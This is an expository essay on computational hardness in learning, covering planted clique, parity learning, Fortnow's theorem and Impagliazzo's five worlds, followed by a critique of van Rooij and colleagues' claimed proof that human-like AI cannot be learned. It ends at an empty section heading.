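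For cases in between, *Low-degree Lower bounds for clustering in moderate dimension* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2026) considers centres that come in opposite pairs, with different pairs at right angles. In two dimensions, the centres could be (Δ, 0), (−Δ, 0), (0, Δ) and (0, −Δ). The points then vary equally in every direction, so methods that look for directions of unusually high variance, such as principal component analysis, find nothing. The centres' average fourth power does depend on direction, since it is Δ⁴/2 along either axis but Δ⁴/4 along the diagonals. Such averages take more data to estimate than variances do.

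When the groups outnumber the dimensions, fast methods can need a huge number of points to recover the groups. Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, analyse groups whose centres are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. With 100 dimensions and 316 groups, their formulas imply that about 5,500 points are enough in principle to recover groups that are only slightly separated. The fast methods they study need about 100 million, because products of two coordinates contain too little information and the methods have to use products of three.

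These figures illustrate how the formulas behave for large n and are not proven limits at these sizes. The 2024 theorem, for example, shows hardness only for separations that are smaller than the upper boundary by a factor of at least (log n)⁶, or about 600,000 for 10,000 points. Later work by Even and colleagues removed this factor for cases with relatively few groups.

### What the evidence for hardness consists of

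A proof that no fast method finds planted cliques smaller than √n would prove P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a fast method could find the largest clique in any graph. Theorists therefore prove only that particular families of methods fail.

Low-degree polynomials are now the most widely used of these families. A method in this family adds up products of the data's entries, with only a few entries in each product. For planted clique, we can write +1 for an edge and −1 for a missing edge, multiply the three values for each set of three vertices, and add up the products. In a purely random graph on a million vertices, the total averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 400 million. A planted clique of k vertices adds about k³/6, which is 4.5 billion, or eleven standard deviations, for k = 3,000, but only 4.5 million, or about a hundredth of a standard deviation, for k = 300.

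Larger patterns don't get around this. For a pattern with v vertices, a planted clique changes the total by an amount proportional to kᵛ, while chance variation is proportional to n^(v/2), so the two are comparable when k is near √n. Kunisky and Mao add together many patterns and can then find cliques that are smaller by a constant factor. Theorists usually study polynomials with up to about log n entries in each product, because these can approximate many of the best algorithms known, including those based on eigenvectors.

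Another family, statistical query algorithms, can obtain averages over the data but can't examine individual points, and each average may contain a small error. In an example that Even and colleagues describe, called "parallel pancakes", K thin, parallel groups resemble a single Gaussian cloud so closely that the first 2K − 1 moments match exactly. A statistical query algorithm takes a very long time to find the direction in which the pancakes are thin.

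Theorists also look for an overlap gap, which means that any two near-best solutions are either almost identical or very different. A method that improves a solution through small changes then can't get from one near-best solution to a very different one without passing through worse solutions. This rules out many local searches, but not methods that work in an entirely different way.

The claim that all fast methods fail when these methods fail is a conjecture. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins proposed conditions under which the failure of low-degree polynomials would imply that every polynomial-time algorithm fails. Roughly, the problem must not depend on how the data are labelled, and it must stay hard with a little added noise. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version about slower algorithms. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026)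 then refuted the standard version.

Mao's counterexample gives each vertex a hidden string of 0s and 1s and applies a random algebraic rule to each pair of strings to decide whether to join the two vertices. Any small set of edges looks exactly like coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials detect nothing. But the graph as a whole contains linear relations. After a suitable transformation, Gaussian elimination detects them in time proportional to the size of the graph, even if fresh coin tosses have replaced a small fraction of the edges.

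Mao concludes that a correct conjecture would have to exclude this kind of algebraic structure. Nobody has found such structure in planted clique or in mixtures of round Gaussian groups, and decades of effort have not produced a polynomial-time method for finding planted cliques that grow more slowly than √n. Carpentier and Verzelen still consider the failure of low-degree polynomials one of the most convincing signs of a barrier. That seems reasonable for these two problems, but the evidence is weaker than the evidence for P ≠ NP, and one clever algorithm could overturn the conclusion.

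### Learning parities

Gaussian elimination also matters for learning parity functions, a standard example of functions that neural networks struggle to learn. A parity function takes d binary inputs and outputs 1 if an odd number of the inputs in a fixed subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees random inputs with their correct outputs and has to work out which inputs are in the subset.

Suppose there are three inputs and the examples are 110 with output 1, 011 with output 1, and 111 with output 0. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for the inputs that matter and 0 for the others. The examples give three equations modulo 2: s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Subtracting the first from the third gives s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the function is the parity of the first and third inputs. For d inputs, Gaussian elimination needs only slightly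 more than d random examples and about d³ steps.

Gradient descent uses the same examples differently. With the usual squared error, the average gradient depends on the hidden function only through correlations between the correct outputs and how small weight changes affect the model's output. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and no single quantity can correlate strongly with many of them. Across N possible parities, its squared correlation averages at most 1/N.

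There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 inputs out of 100, so a typical correlation is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. An average over m examples has a chance error of about 1/√m, so the learner would need about 10²⁹ examples before the correlation exceeded that error. Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove a version of this argument for finite data sets in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. If the subset contains a fixed share of the inputs, no method that uses only a polynomial number of approximate gradients can learn a typical parity.

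The theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the small errors in the gradients, and that the learner sees only averages over the examples. Kim and Suzuki acknowledge that without these restrictions, some networks trained by gradient descent on individual examples can learn parities in polynomial time. That doesn't mean ordinary networks will succeed.

Parities of a few inputs are easier to learn because there are fewer of them, with only 19,600 ways to choose three inputs from 50. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak 2022) reports that a variety of networks learn the parity of k inputs out of n in a number of steps that grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, close to the lower limit for statistical query algorithms. Accuracy jumps suddenly after a long period with no visible improvement, although the weights have been moving toward the solution throughout.

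Noise makes Gaussian elimination unreliable. One wrong equation can make the whole solution wrong, and if each output has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 examples are all correct is about 10⁻⁴⁶. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for learning parities with such noise, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that none exists.

### Showing the intermediate steps

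Parities become much easier to learn if the training examples include intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki break the parity of eight inputs into four parities of two inputs each, then combine the results in pairs until one is left. At each step, the learner only has to find which two values to combine. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 possible pairs, so the correlation to look for is about 1/70 instead of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Kim and Suzuki prove that a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, can learn any such parity in one gradient step if the training data include the correct intermediate values.

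Experiments with small transformers show the same effect. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), models trained to write out intermediate steps computed parity perfectly at every length tested, from 8 to 256. When the researchers erased the steps, accuracy fell to between 49.3% and 50.9%, the same as guessing. Models trained without written steps could still learn parity when they were given the running result as a target at each position, and 15 of 18 such training runs succeeded.

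The order of the steps matters too. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained transformers on parities of up to 90 inputs out of 100. When the steps went through the relevant inputs in the same order in every example, the number of examples needed for 95% accuracy hardly depended on how many inputs were relevant. When the order varied between examples, the number of examples needed grew almost in proportion to the number of relevant inputs.

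Intermediate steps make parities learnable because they contain information that is hard to extract from the final outputs. But whoever writes the steps must already know which inputs matter, so the result doesn't show that a network could discover an unknown parity by itself. The result applies best to tasks for which people have already written out their steps, as in textbooks with worked solutions.

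### Why learning circuits would break encryption

For noiseless parities, the difficulty comes from gradient methods, and another algorithm removes it. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant found a more general obstacle. They showed that a fast method for learning arbitrary logic circuits from examples would break cryptography, as Fortnow (2026) notes in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*

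In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key. An attacker can therefore pick random messages, encrypt them, and record each encrypted message together with the last bit of the original. This gives her as many correctly labelled examples as she wants. A small circuit with the private key built in computes the label from the encrypted message, so a simple function fits all her data. If she had a fast method for learning any small circuit, she could use it to predict the last bit of other people's messages without the key. For encryption schemes such as RSA, predicting that bit noticeably better than chance is as hard as decrypting the whole message.

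A learner can sometimes get around Blum and Rivest's result by using a larger network than their three-node one. A larger network doesn't help the attacker, because the attacker's model can already take any form as long as it predicts the bit. The hard instances are also typical, since they arise whenever someone chooses a key at random.

The result depends on the encryption being secure, which nobody has proved. It also concerns learners that must succeed for every small circuit, so a method can fail on encrypted messages and still work well on photographs or ordinary text.

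### Fortnow's theorem

Fortnow explains what a good model does with data it can't predict when that data is the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. The generator is secure if no efficient program can tell its output from truly random bits. For example, a generator with a 256-bit seed and 1,000-bit outputs can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, but if it is secure, no efficient program can tell its outputs from strings drawn at random from the full set.

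The theorem applies to models that can efficiently calculate the probability they give to any string. Language models calculate a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) in turn, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text. Fortnow allows the model any polynomial number of stored weights, however it obtained them, so the theorem doesn't depend on the training method.

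He measures fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If D is the true distribution and μ is the model,

KL(D‖μ) = the average of log₂(D(x)/μ(x)), for x drawn from D.

This is the average number of bits wasted by someone who compresses data from D using the model's probabilities. It is zero only if the model is exactly right. If the generator's outputs are all different, encoding each one takes 256 bits with a perfect model. It takes 1,000 bits with the uniform distribution U, which gives every string the same probability, so using U wastes 744 bits.

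Fortnow proves that if an efficient model fits the generator's output at least as well as the uniform distribution does, so that KL(D‖μ) ≤ KL(D‖U), then KL(U‖μ) is negligible. Negligible means that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n, the length of the output. In other words, the model must itself be almost uniform. The proof uses the quantity

f(x) = log₂(1/μ(x)) − n,

which is how many more bits the model needs for the string x than the uniform distribution does.

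1. On the generator's output, the average of f is KL(D‖μ) − KL(D‖U), which is zero or less by assumption.
2. On truly random strings, the average of f is KL(U‖μ), which is never below zero.
3. An efficient program can compute f, so the two averages can differ only negligibly. Otherwise f would provide a test that tells the generator's output from random strings.
4. The average on random strings is therefore at most negligibly above zero, so KL(U‖μ) is negligible.

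Step 3 also requires that f never becomes too large, so the theorem assumes that the model gives every string at least a minimum probability. Fortnow argues that neural networks meet this condition because the formula they use to produce probabilities never outputs zero. Without this assumption, he can still prove that the model is close to uniform by a weaker measure.

A short program and a 256-bit seed determine all of the generator's output, so in one sense it is far from random. But an efficient model can't exploit this, so the best it can do is treat the output as coin tosses. Fortnow sees this as an illustration of how machine learning handles a complicated world. He writes that restricting a model to probabilities it can compute "forces the machines to treat this complexity as random events". Similarly, a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain without calculating the path of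 every air current.

This plausibly explains how a model can be useful without being able to compute everything, but the theorem supports only part of the explanation. It covers an extreme case with nothing to predict, where even the best efficient model is useless. In most real data, only some of the structure is predictable, and the theorem doesn't show that training will find that part.

Fortnow gives an example of an efficient model that there may be no efficient way to learn. Suppose each string is an encrypted message followed by the original, with the same secret key used every time. A model with the key among its weights could compute all the probabilities exactly, since the first half looks random and the second half follows from it. But a training method that found this model would break the cipher.

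### Five possible worlds

A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether any of these problems is hard on typical instances. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, all consistent with what theorists had proved, that differ in how hard typical instances are and whether cryptography is possible. "Typical" here means drawn from a polynomial-time sampleable distribution, which is one that an efficient randomised program can sample from. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs.

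| World | What is true there | Typical instances of NP problems |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something almost as useful | Easy, as are the worst ones |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but hard instances are rare | Easy for every sampleable distribution |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but there are no one-way functions | Hard for some distributions, but nobody can generate hard instances along with their solutions |
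| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Hard for some distributions, even when the person who made the instance knows the solution |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Hard in the same way, and strangers can use the hardness to communicate secretly |

A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only the first world, at least in its simplest form, and Heuristica would remain possible. In Heuristica, k-means and SAT would still be NP-hard, but for any distribution that an efficient program can sample, some fast method would solve nearly all instances. Planted cliques would be easy to find, and encryption would not be secure.

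If planted cliques smaller than √n are hard to find, we don't live in Heuristica or Pessiland either. The person who plants a clique knows where it is, so she has produced a hard problem together with its solution, which is enough to build a one-way function. Pessiland would be the worst world for someone with practical problems to solve, because typical instances could be hard and there would still be no secure encryption. Some learning would be possible even there. Fortnow credits Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima with showing in 2023 that, without cryptography, a learner can learn certain distributions well, but only those with a relatively small starting state.

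Most cryptographers work as if we live in Cryptomania, and online banking depends on that being true. In that world, some sampleable distributions are too hard for any fast learner, but the five-world classification doesn't determine whether images, language or human behaviour are among them. Fortnow observed in 2022 that many of the benefits people had expected from P = NP were arriving while encryption stayed secure. He calls this combination "Optiland", the supposedly impossible opposite of Pessiland. It contradicts no theorem as long as the problems people want to solve rarely resemble the ones that cryptographers design to be hard.

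## The claimed proof that learning cannot produce human-like AI

Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that human behaviour is among the distributions that no fast learner can learn, and therefore that no machine could learn from examples, in a realistic amount of time, to behave even roughly like people. However, their theorem concerns learning in general, and they do not show that it applies to human behaviour.

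### Why cognitive scientists wanted a proof

The paper is mainly about cognitive science. It criticizes researchers who treat trained AI systems as models of the human mind, or use them in place of people in psychological experiments. It traces these practices to a view it calls "makeism", which holds that engineers can build human cognition in a computer and that building it is enough to explain it. The paper accepts that cognition may be a form of computation, and it supports continuing to use computational ideas to make theories precise. But it denies that engineers could therefore build a mind in practice.

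Part of their case doesn't depend on a theorem. A computer can sort a list by several methods, and the sorted list doesn't show which one it used. Similarly, a system could match human behaviour perfectly but work quite differently inside. A news item from Radboud University reports a similar comparison with tide tables. People used these tables to predict the tides long before they understood the cause, but the tables don't explain the tides. So a psychologist could reject makeism even if human behaviour were easy to imitate.

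The theorem is meant to support the stronger claim that imitation is out of reach. If that claim is true, any AI system that engineers produce in the next few decades will be what van Rooij and colleagues call a "decoy", which looks human-like until someone tests it properly.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

The paper describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for, and they contain no errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including methods not yet invented, and she is guaranteed that a suitable algorithm exists. Real engineers have to use data scraped from the internet, often without its context. The paper argues that if the task is infeasible for Dr Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

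Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Both are strings of bits, and n is the length of s. The pairs are drawn from a distribution D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s, so a program that picked behaviours at random would be right with probability |B_s|/|B|. K is the amount of memory available for the finished program.

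The AI-by-Learning problem is then as follows. Given K and a way of sampling from D, find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), for situations s drawn from D.

Here δ and ε can be any non-negligible functions, meaning that each stays above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large enough.

This is a very low standard. Suppose there are a million possible behaviours in each situation and a thousand of them are human-like, so a random choice would be human-like 0.1% of the time. A program that gives a human-like response 5.1% of the time has an advantage of 0.05. If the learning method produces such a program in one attempt out of ten, δ is 0.1. A proof that no fast method can do even this well on human behaviour would be a powerful result.

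### How the proof works

Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that a certain question about labelled examples is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues call their version of this question Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies a size limit k and a way to sample n-bit inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1. It also comes with a promise that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size at most k predicts every label correctly.
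- **Chance:** no program of size at most k, however slow, is right with probability above ½ + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to decide which case holds. For n = 1,000 and c = ½, the extra term in the second case is about one in three billion, so the two cases are almost as far apart as possible. They are still hard to distinguish because Hirahara in effect encrypts the labels. Random functions serve as keys, and a program can predict the labels only if it contains enough keys. A short program has room for only a few, and it is NP-hard to determine whether a few are enough.

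The Ingenia Theorem turns a fast learner into a fast method for this problem. Suppose some learner solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. We call the inputs "situations" and the labels "behaviours", set K equal to k, and do the following:

1. Run the learner on samples from the distribution to get a program.
2. Test the program on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
3. Repeat these two steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
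4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

In the perfect case, a short, efficient program exists, so the learner must sometimes find a program that beats chance by a non-negligible margin. In the chance case, no program of the permitted length can do so.

The tests don't take many samples. If the advantage is 0.05, we need to distinguish a program that is right 55% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time, so we can set the threshold at 52.5%. A standard bound shows that ln(100)/(2 × 0.025²), or about 3,700, samples are enough to classify a single program correctly with 99% probability. If the learner succeeds only once in ten attempts, 44 runs give a 99% chance of at least one success. Each of the 44 programs then needs about 6,700 test samples, because testing more programs makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. The totals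 stay polynomial as long as δ and ε are non-negligible.

A fast learner would therefore provide a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and so every problem in NP. Both the test and Hirahara's reduction use randomness, so the exact conclusion is that no such learner exists unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP, which few theorists believe.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that scaling up would take astronomical amounts of both samples and time. Their proof doesn't support the claim about samples. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of k bits or fewer, and a program that is right less than 55% of the time has a probability below 0.55ᵐ of passing m random tests in a row. For k = 1,000, about 1,170 examples are therefore enough to make it 99% certain that any program within that size limit that fits them all is right at least 55% of the time. In the perfect case such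 a program exists, and an unlimited search would find it, so the difficulty is the time the search takes.

### The limit on program length

In the paper, K stands for the computer memory of the engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can always buy more. According to the paper, anyone who expects machine learning to produce human-level AI assumes that machine learning will keep working as K grows.

But in the proof, more memory makes the hard instances easy. The chance case excludes only programs up to a certain length. Hirahara's theorem also excludes programs longer than that limit by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, but not much longer ones. He points out that Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule that fits the data. The rule is a parity function, like those that gradient descent struggles to learn. Deciding whether a much shorter program could express the rule is NP-hard.

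Writing down a parity function of n inputs takes about n bits, one per input to mark whether it counts, plus a few fixed instructions. The limit K in the hard instances must therefore be smaller than n, so the engineer's whole program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. If a situation takes a million bits to describe, the program must fit in less than 125 kilobytes. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves mention neural networks with tens of millions of parameters. An engineer with that much memory could run Gaussian elimination on Hirahara's examples and predict the labels.

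Learning may still be hard for engineers with plenty of memory. Kearns and Valiant's result covers programs of any practical length, but it assumes secure encryption. Hirahara explains why it is difficult to get the same result from NP-hardness. In 2008 Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that a common type of reduction can't prove this kind of learning NP-hard unless the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of complexity classes built on NP, collapses. Most theorists think it doesn't. They also showed that any NP-hardness proof would rule out Pessiland, the world in which typical instances can be hard but cryptography is impossible. Even increasing Hirahara's margin on program length to a factor of 1.01n would rule out Heuristica, the world in which hard instances exist but are rare. Proving the Ingenia Theorem for programs of every polynomial length from NP-hardness alone would be a breakthrough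 in complexity theory.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) has since claimed the first NP-hardness results against learners that can output any kind of efficient program, for a restricted class of circuits. One of its main results is about learners limited to close to the minimum number of examples, a restriction that does not apply to Dr Ingenia.

The simplest repair would be to assume secure encryption from the start. A fast learner then couldn't do better than chance on encrypted labels, no matter how much memory it had. That would fix the problem with K, but it wouldn't connect encrypted labels to anything people do.

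### Two meanings of D

This missing connection is the main point of Guerzhoy's critique, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that an efficient program can sample. The argument starts with a learner that is assumed to work on human behaviour and then applies it to Hirahara's encrypted labels, which that assumption does not cover.

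According to Guerzhoy, the learner in the paper's appendix must work "regardless of the distribution". The proof can be valid with that requirement, but AI-by-Learning then becomes the problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples. Theorists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some of these functions can't be learned under standard assumptions.

To show that the argument is flawed, Guerzhoy applies the same proof to the labelled photographs in ImageNet. Every step still works if we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", because the proof requires only that a program can sample D. The proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done it well since 2012.

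Guerzhoy gives another example, in which the task is to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The learner only has to find one cut-off, but the proof would apply to this task equally well. A defender could object to the ImageNet example because ImageNet has a fixed size, while NP-hardness concerns how difficulty grows with input size. The brightness task avoids this objection because it makes sense for images of every size.

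If human cognition is an efficient computation, human behaviour belongs to the set of sampleable distributions. But that doesn't make it hard to learn, just as SAT formulas with only two literals per clause are easy to solve although SAT is NP-complete. For the same reason, Guerzhoy rejects the claim that Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. The proof makes her task easier in several ways, but also harder, because it requires a method that works on every sampleable distribution.

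If we treat human behaviour as one fixed distribution, AI-by-Learning can't be NP-hard for it unless P = NP. As with any single instance, a program that simply prints the answer, here a suitably human-like algorithm, solves the problem quickly, even though nobody knows how to write that program. A hardness theorem needs an infinite family of distributions, such as the behaviour of all possible human-like minds, and would have to define which minds belong to that family.

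Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help. If engineers could quickly learn models of language, perception and reasoning and quickly combine them, they would have a fast method for learning all of cognition, which the theorem rules out. This argument is valid only if cognition as a whole is intractable to learn, so it has the same gap.

### Barriers to repairing the proof

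Guerzhoy thinks that someone could try to prove that human behaviour itself is hard to learn, and he describes three barriers to doing so.

One objection is that the proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. A reduction would have to translate every instance of some NP-hard problem into a distribution of things that people might really do, and without a definition nobody could check that it did. Guerzhoy argues that such a distribution is highly structured. When people play chess, for instance, their moves follow the rules. The argument is a reply to the possible defence that people behave in so many ways that the distribution is almost arbitrary. Requiring the distribution D to be sampleable does not exclude distributions without such structure, including ones that produce strings of words no person would write.

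Inductive bias is another barrier to proving that learning cannot produce human-like AI. Convolutional networks learn well from photographs because their design suits natural images, and some other design might suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy says we may never find such a design, but nobody has proved that none exists. He accepts that this is no objection to the original proof, which covers every learner and therefore every bias. Inductive bias becomes important once the proof is limited to human behaviour, because a learner designed for a narrow family of distributions can do well on that family and fail everywhere else.

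The remaining barrier concerns the most promising way to repair the proof, which is to find some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn.

### Does human behaviour include arbitrary computation?

A person following instructions with pen, paper and enough time can in principle carry out any computation, and van Rooij and colleagues cite this as a reason to think that a model of cognition must be very powerful. Human behaviour may therefore already include the hard distributions. For example, a clerk could decrypt messages by hand with a secret key and write down the last bit of each. This is human behaviour, and if the encryption is secure, no fast learner can predict those bits from the encrypted messages.

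Guerzhoy raises several problems with this argument. Human working memory is small, so the clerk has to write down intermediate steps. If the data include those steps, the task may become much easier to learn, as it does for parities. Removing the steps and the key from the data makes the task unnatural. Nobody would call a system less than human for failing to guess the contents of a secret pad. Another person who saw only the encrypted messages couldn't predict the clerk's answers either.

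If the situation instead includes the key and the instructions, the learner has to carry out those instructions. A single interpreter, a program that runs other programs, can do this for every algorithm, and programmers have been writing interpreters for decades. Guerzhoy also suggests that people may carry out only algorithms they already know, or ones close to them. If code for those algorithms is in the training data, a learner could probably use it.

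The low standard in AI-by-Learning also counts against this repair. Suppose that 1% of situations involve decryption and that a program does no better than chance on them. If chance is 50% and the program is right 60% of the time in the rest, it is right 59.9% of the time overall, which easily meets the standard. AI-by-Learning would be hard only if the hard situations made up almost all of human behaviour. The proof could instead require success in every kind of situation, but it would then no longer support the claim that even a rough imitation is intractable.

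A better candidate would be something that people do well without being able to say how, such as recognising a face or noticing that a sentence sounds wrong. A human-like system would need such abilities, and they may turn out to be very hard to learn from examples. But a proof would have to show that they contain something like encryption, and no one has given a reason to think they do.

### The authors' side

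Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy's objection. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij has stressed on social media that D is not completely arbitrary, because an efficient program must be able to sample it. This restriction makes the theorem stronger than one about all conceivable data, but it doesn't answer the objection, since the sampleable distributions still include the encrypted ones.

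Neerlandistiek (2024) reports a more careful version of the claim from a lecture by van Rooij. In this version, the theorem shows that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models", so an engineer who assumes nothing about how the mind works can't count on learning it from data. Apart from the problem with program length, that conclusion is reasonable. But every learning method makes assumptions through its inductive bias, and the conclusion doesn't cover an engineer whose assumptions happen to be good. The paper's abstract leaves out the qualification and says that creating human-like systems is "intrinsically computationally intractable".

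Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. But in 2026 van Rooij and Guest repeated the stronger claim that approximating human cognition by machine learning is intractable. They also wrote that careful tests, or even common sense, can expose current systems as decoys.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, credits the original paper with being precise enough to check. He sorts arguments against language models by the limit they claim, which may be that no computer could produce human-level language, that a computer would take too long to do so, or that neural networks can't represent the necessary mechanism. He classes the Ingenia Theorem as a claim about learning, where a suitable program may exist and run fast but be impossible to find from a feasible amount of data. Many of the other arguments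 turn out to be about learning too, even when they seem to be about something else. He finds that even those that can be stated formally are far from proven.

### What measured progress can test

Even if the Ingenia Theorem applied to human behaviour, no score on a fixed test could confirm or refute it, because the theorem gives no size at which learning becomes impractical.

Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless draw conclusions about existing systems. They write that these systems fail to approximate human behaviour even by the theorem's low standard, and that better systems will still be "wrong in exponentially many situations". The second claim is weaker than it sounds. If each situation is described by 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, and a system that was right in 99% of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁸.

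Learned systems easily beat the low standard on at least one narrow task, classifying ImageNet photographs. People supplied the labels, so the labels record human behaviour, and neural networks do far better than the 0.1% accuracy expected from choosing among 1,000 labels at random. One could fairly reply that classifying photographs into fixed categories is not a general ability, and that the theorem is meant for abilities such as language and reasoning, which people can apply to an unlimited range of situations. But if success on a fixed test doesn't count against the theorem, failure on one shouldn't count in its favour, and the paper does cite failures as something the theorem predicts. The paper also says that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. If every success is a sign of poor testing, no result could count against the paper's view.

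In 2026, Green and colleagues' coding agent wrote specialised SAT solvers, most of which beat recent competition winners, something few people could have managed. But shuffling a formula, which makes no logical difference, was enough to make one of the solvers fail. Van Rooij and colleagues tell researchers to look for this kind of weakness.

Even the good results don't show that a system has general intelligence as van Rooij and colleagues use the term, which covers arbitrary new problems. Their example is someone who plays chess, works out why her opponent left the room angry, and later uses the episode in a novel. A benchmark can only include problems that its designers thought of, so a system can do well on all of them and still fail on something unexpected.

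One can doubt current methods without relying on complexity theory. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, describes the commercial investment in language models as a bet that superhuman AI could emerge just from learning patterns in language at a large enough scale. He thinks there is far more to intelligence than language, and he prefers to combine language with probabilistic programs and Bayesian models of cognition. Researchers can test his view at practical sizes, for example by comparing systems with and without these additions on the same unfamiliar tasks.

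## Other arguments that intractability limits intelligence

In the Ingenia Theorem, the limit on machine intelligence comes from the difficulty of learning, but other writers have used complexity theory to argue for different limits. Some argue that thinking is intractable, which would keep computers below human level however engineers built them. Others accept that a computer could match people but argue that it could never far surpass them, because even the cleverest machine would face the same hard problems.

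### The frame problem

Suppose a robot carries a tray from the kitchen to the garden. It has to work out that the cup on the tray has moved, and that the colour of the cup, the time of the next train and almost everything else it believes are the same as before. Finding an efficient way to do this is the frame problem. With 1,000 kinds of action and 10,000 facts, listing everything that each action leaves unchanged would take up to ten million statements. A more natural rule is to keep as many old beliefs as possible without contradicting the new belief. But if n beliefs are in doubt, the robot could keep any of 2ⁿ combinations of them.

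The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the frame problem against computational theories of the mind in his book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He worried that almost any belief can turn out to be relevant to any other. For example, a juror who remembers that the clocks went back on Sunday may realise that a witness got the time wrong. A reasoner therefore can't safely ignore anything in advance, and checking everything takes too long. Fodor concluded that this part of thinking probably isn't computation of the usual kind. If he was right, an ordinary computer could not reach human-level intelligence.

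In his 2026 survey of arguments against language models, Guerzhoy classes the argument from the frame problem as a claim that human-level thought *may* be intractable, not that it is, because the frame problem is intractable only in general and nobody claims that people always solve it exactly. Jurors, for example, often miss the relevant fact. To match people, a machine would only have to notice relevant facts about as often as they do, and the hardness of the exact problem doesn't show that this is hard.

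### The tractable cognition thesis

Van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, draws the opposite lesson from results like these. Brains have limited time and memory, so the functions they compute must be tractable. A theory that describes a mental ability as an NP-hard function probably misdescribes the task or the inputs that people can handle.

Fodor and van Rooij can agree that people form sensible beliefs quickly and that the general frame problem is intractable. Fodor rejects the idea that people form these beliefs by ordinary computation, while on van Rooij's approach we would conclude that people aren't solving the general problem. The second conclusion seems the smaller step, since people visibly fail at the general problem and nobody has a worked-out account of non-computational thinking.

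The thesis usually defines "tractable" as solvable in polynomial time, but van Rooij argues that this may rule out theories that are true. She proposes fixed-parameter tractability instead, which allows time that is exponential in some quantity that stays small. If an event puts only ten of a million beliefs in doubt, trying every combination of the ten takes 1,024 attempts, or about a billion steps if each attempt takes a million. This doesn't fully answer Fodor, because something still has to pick out the ten.

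Some evidence supports the looser definition. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews research on how people sort things into categories, understand sentences and reason about each other. In several cases, polynomial time was too strict, but fixed-parameter tractability fitted. In one case of social reasoning, however, the difficulty people experienced didn't match the computational difficulty.

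Psychologists often respond to an intractability result by saying that the brain uses a heuristic. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, reject this response for much the same reason that van Rooij and others had rejected the appeal to approximation in Bayesian models. They argue that a heuristic whose answers sometimes differ from the theory's doesn't compute the function the theory describes, so the theory needs revising.

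If the thesis is right, a program with human abilities can run in a reasonable time, which removes one possible obstacle to human-level AI. But the thesis doesn't imply that anyone can find the program. Van Rooij's 2008 claim that human thinking is tractable is therefore consistent with her 2024 claim that learning it from examples is intractable.

### The argument from evolution

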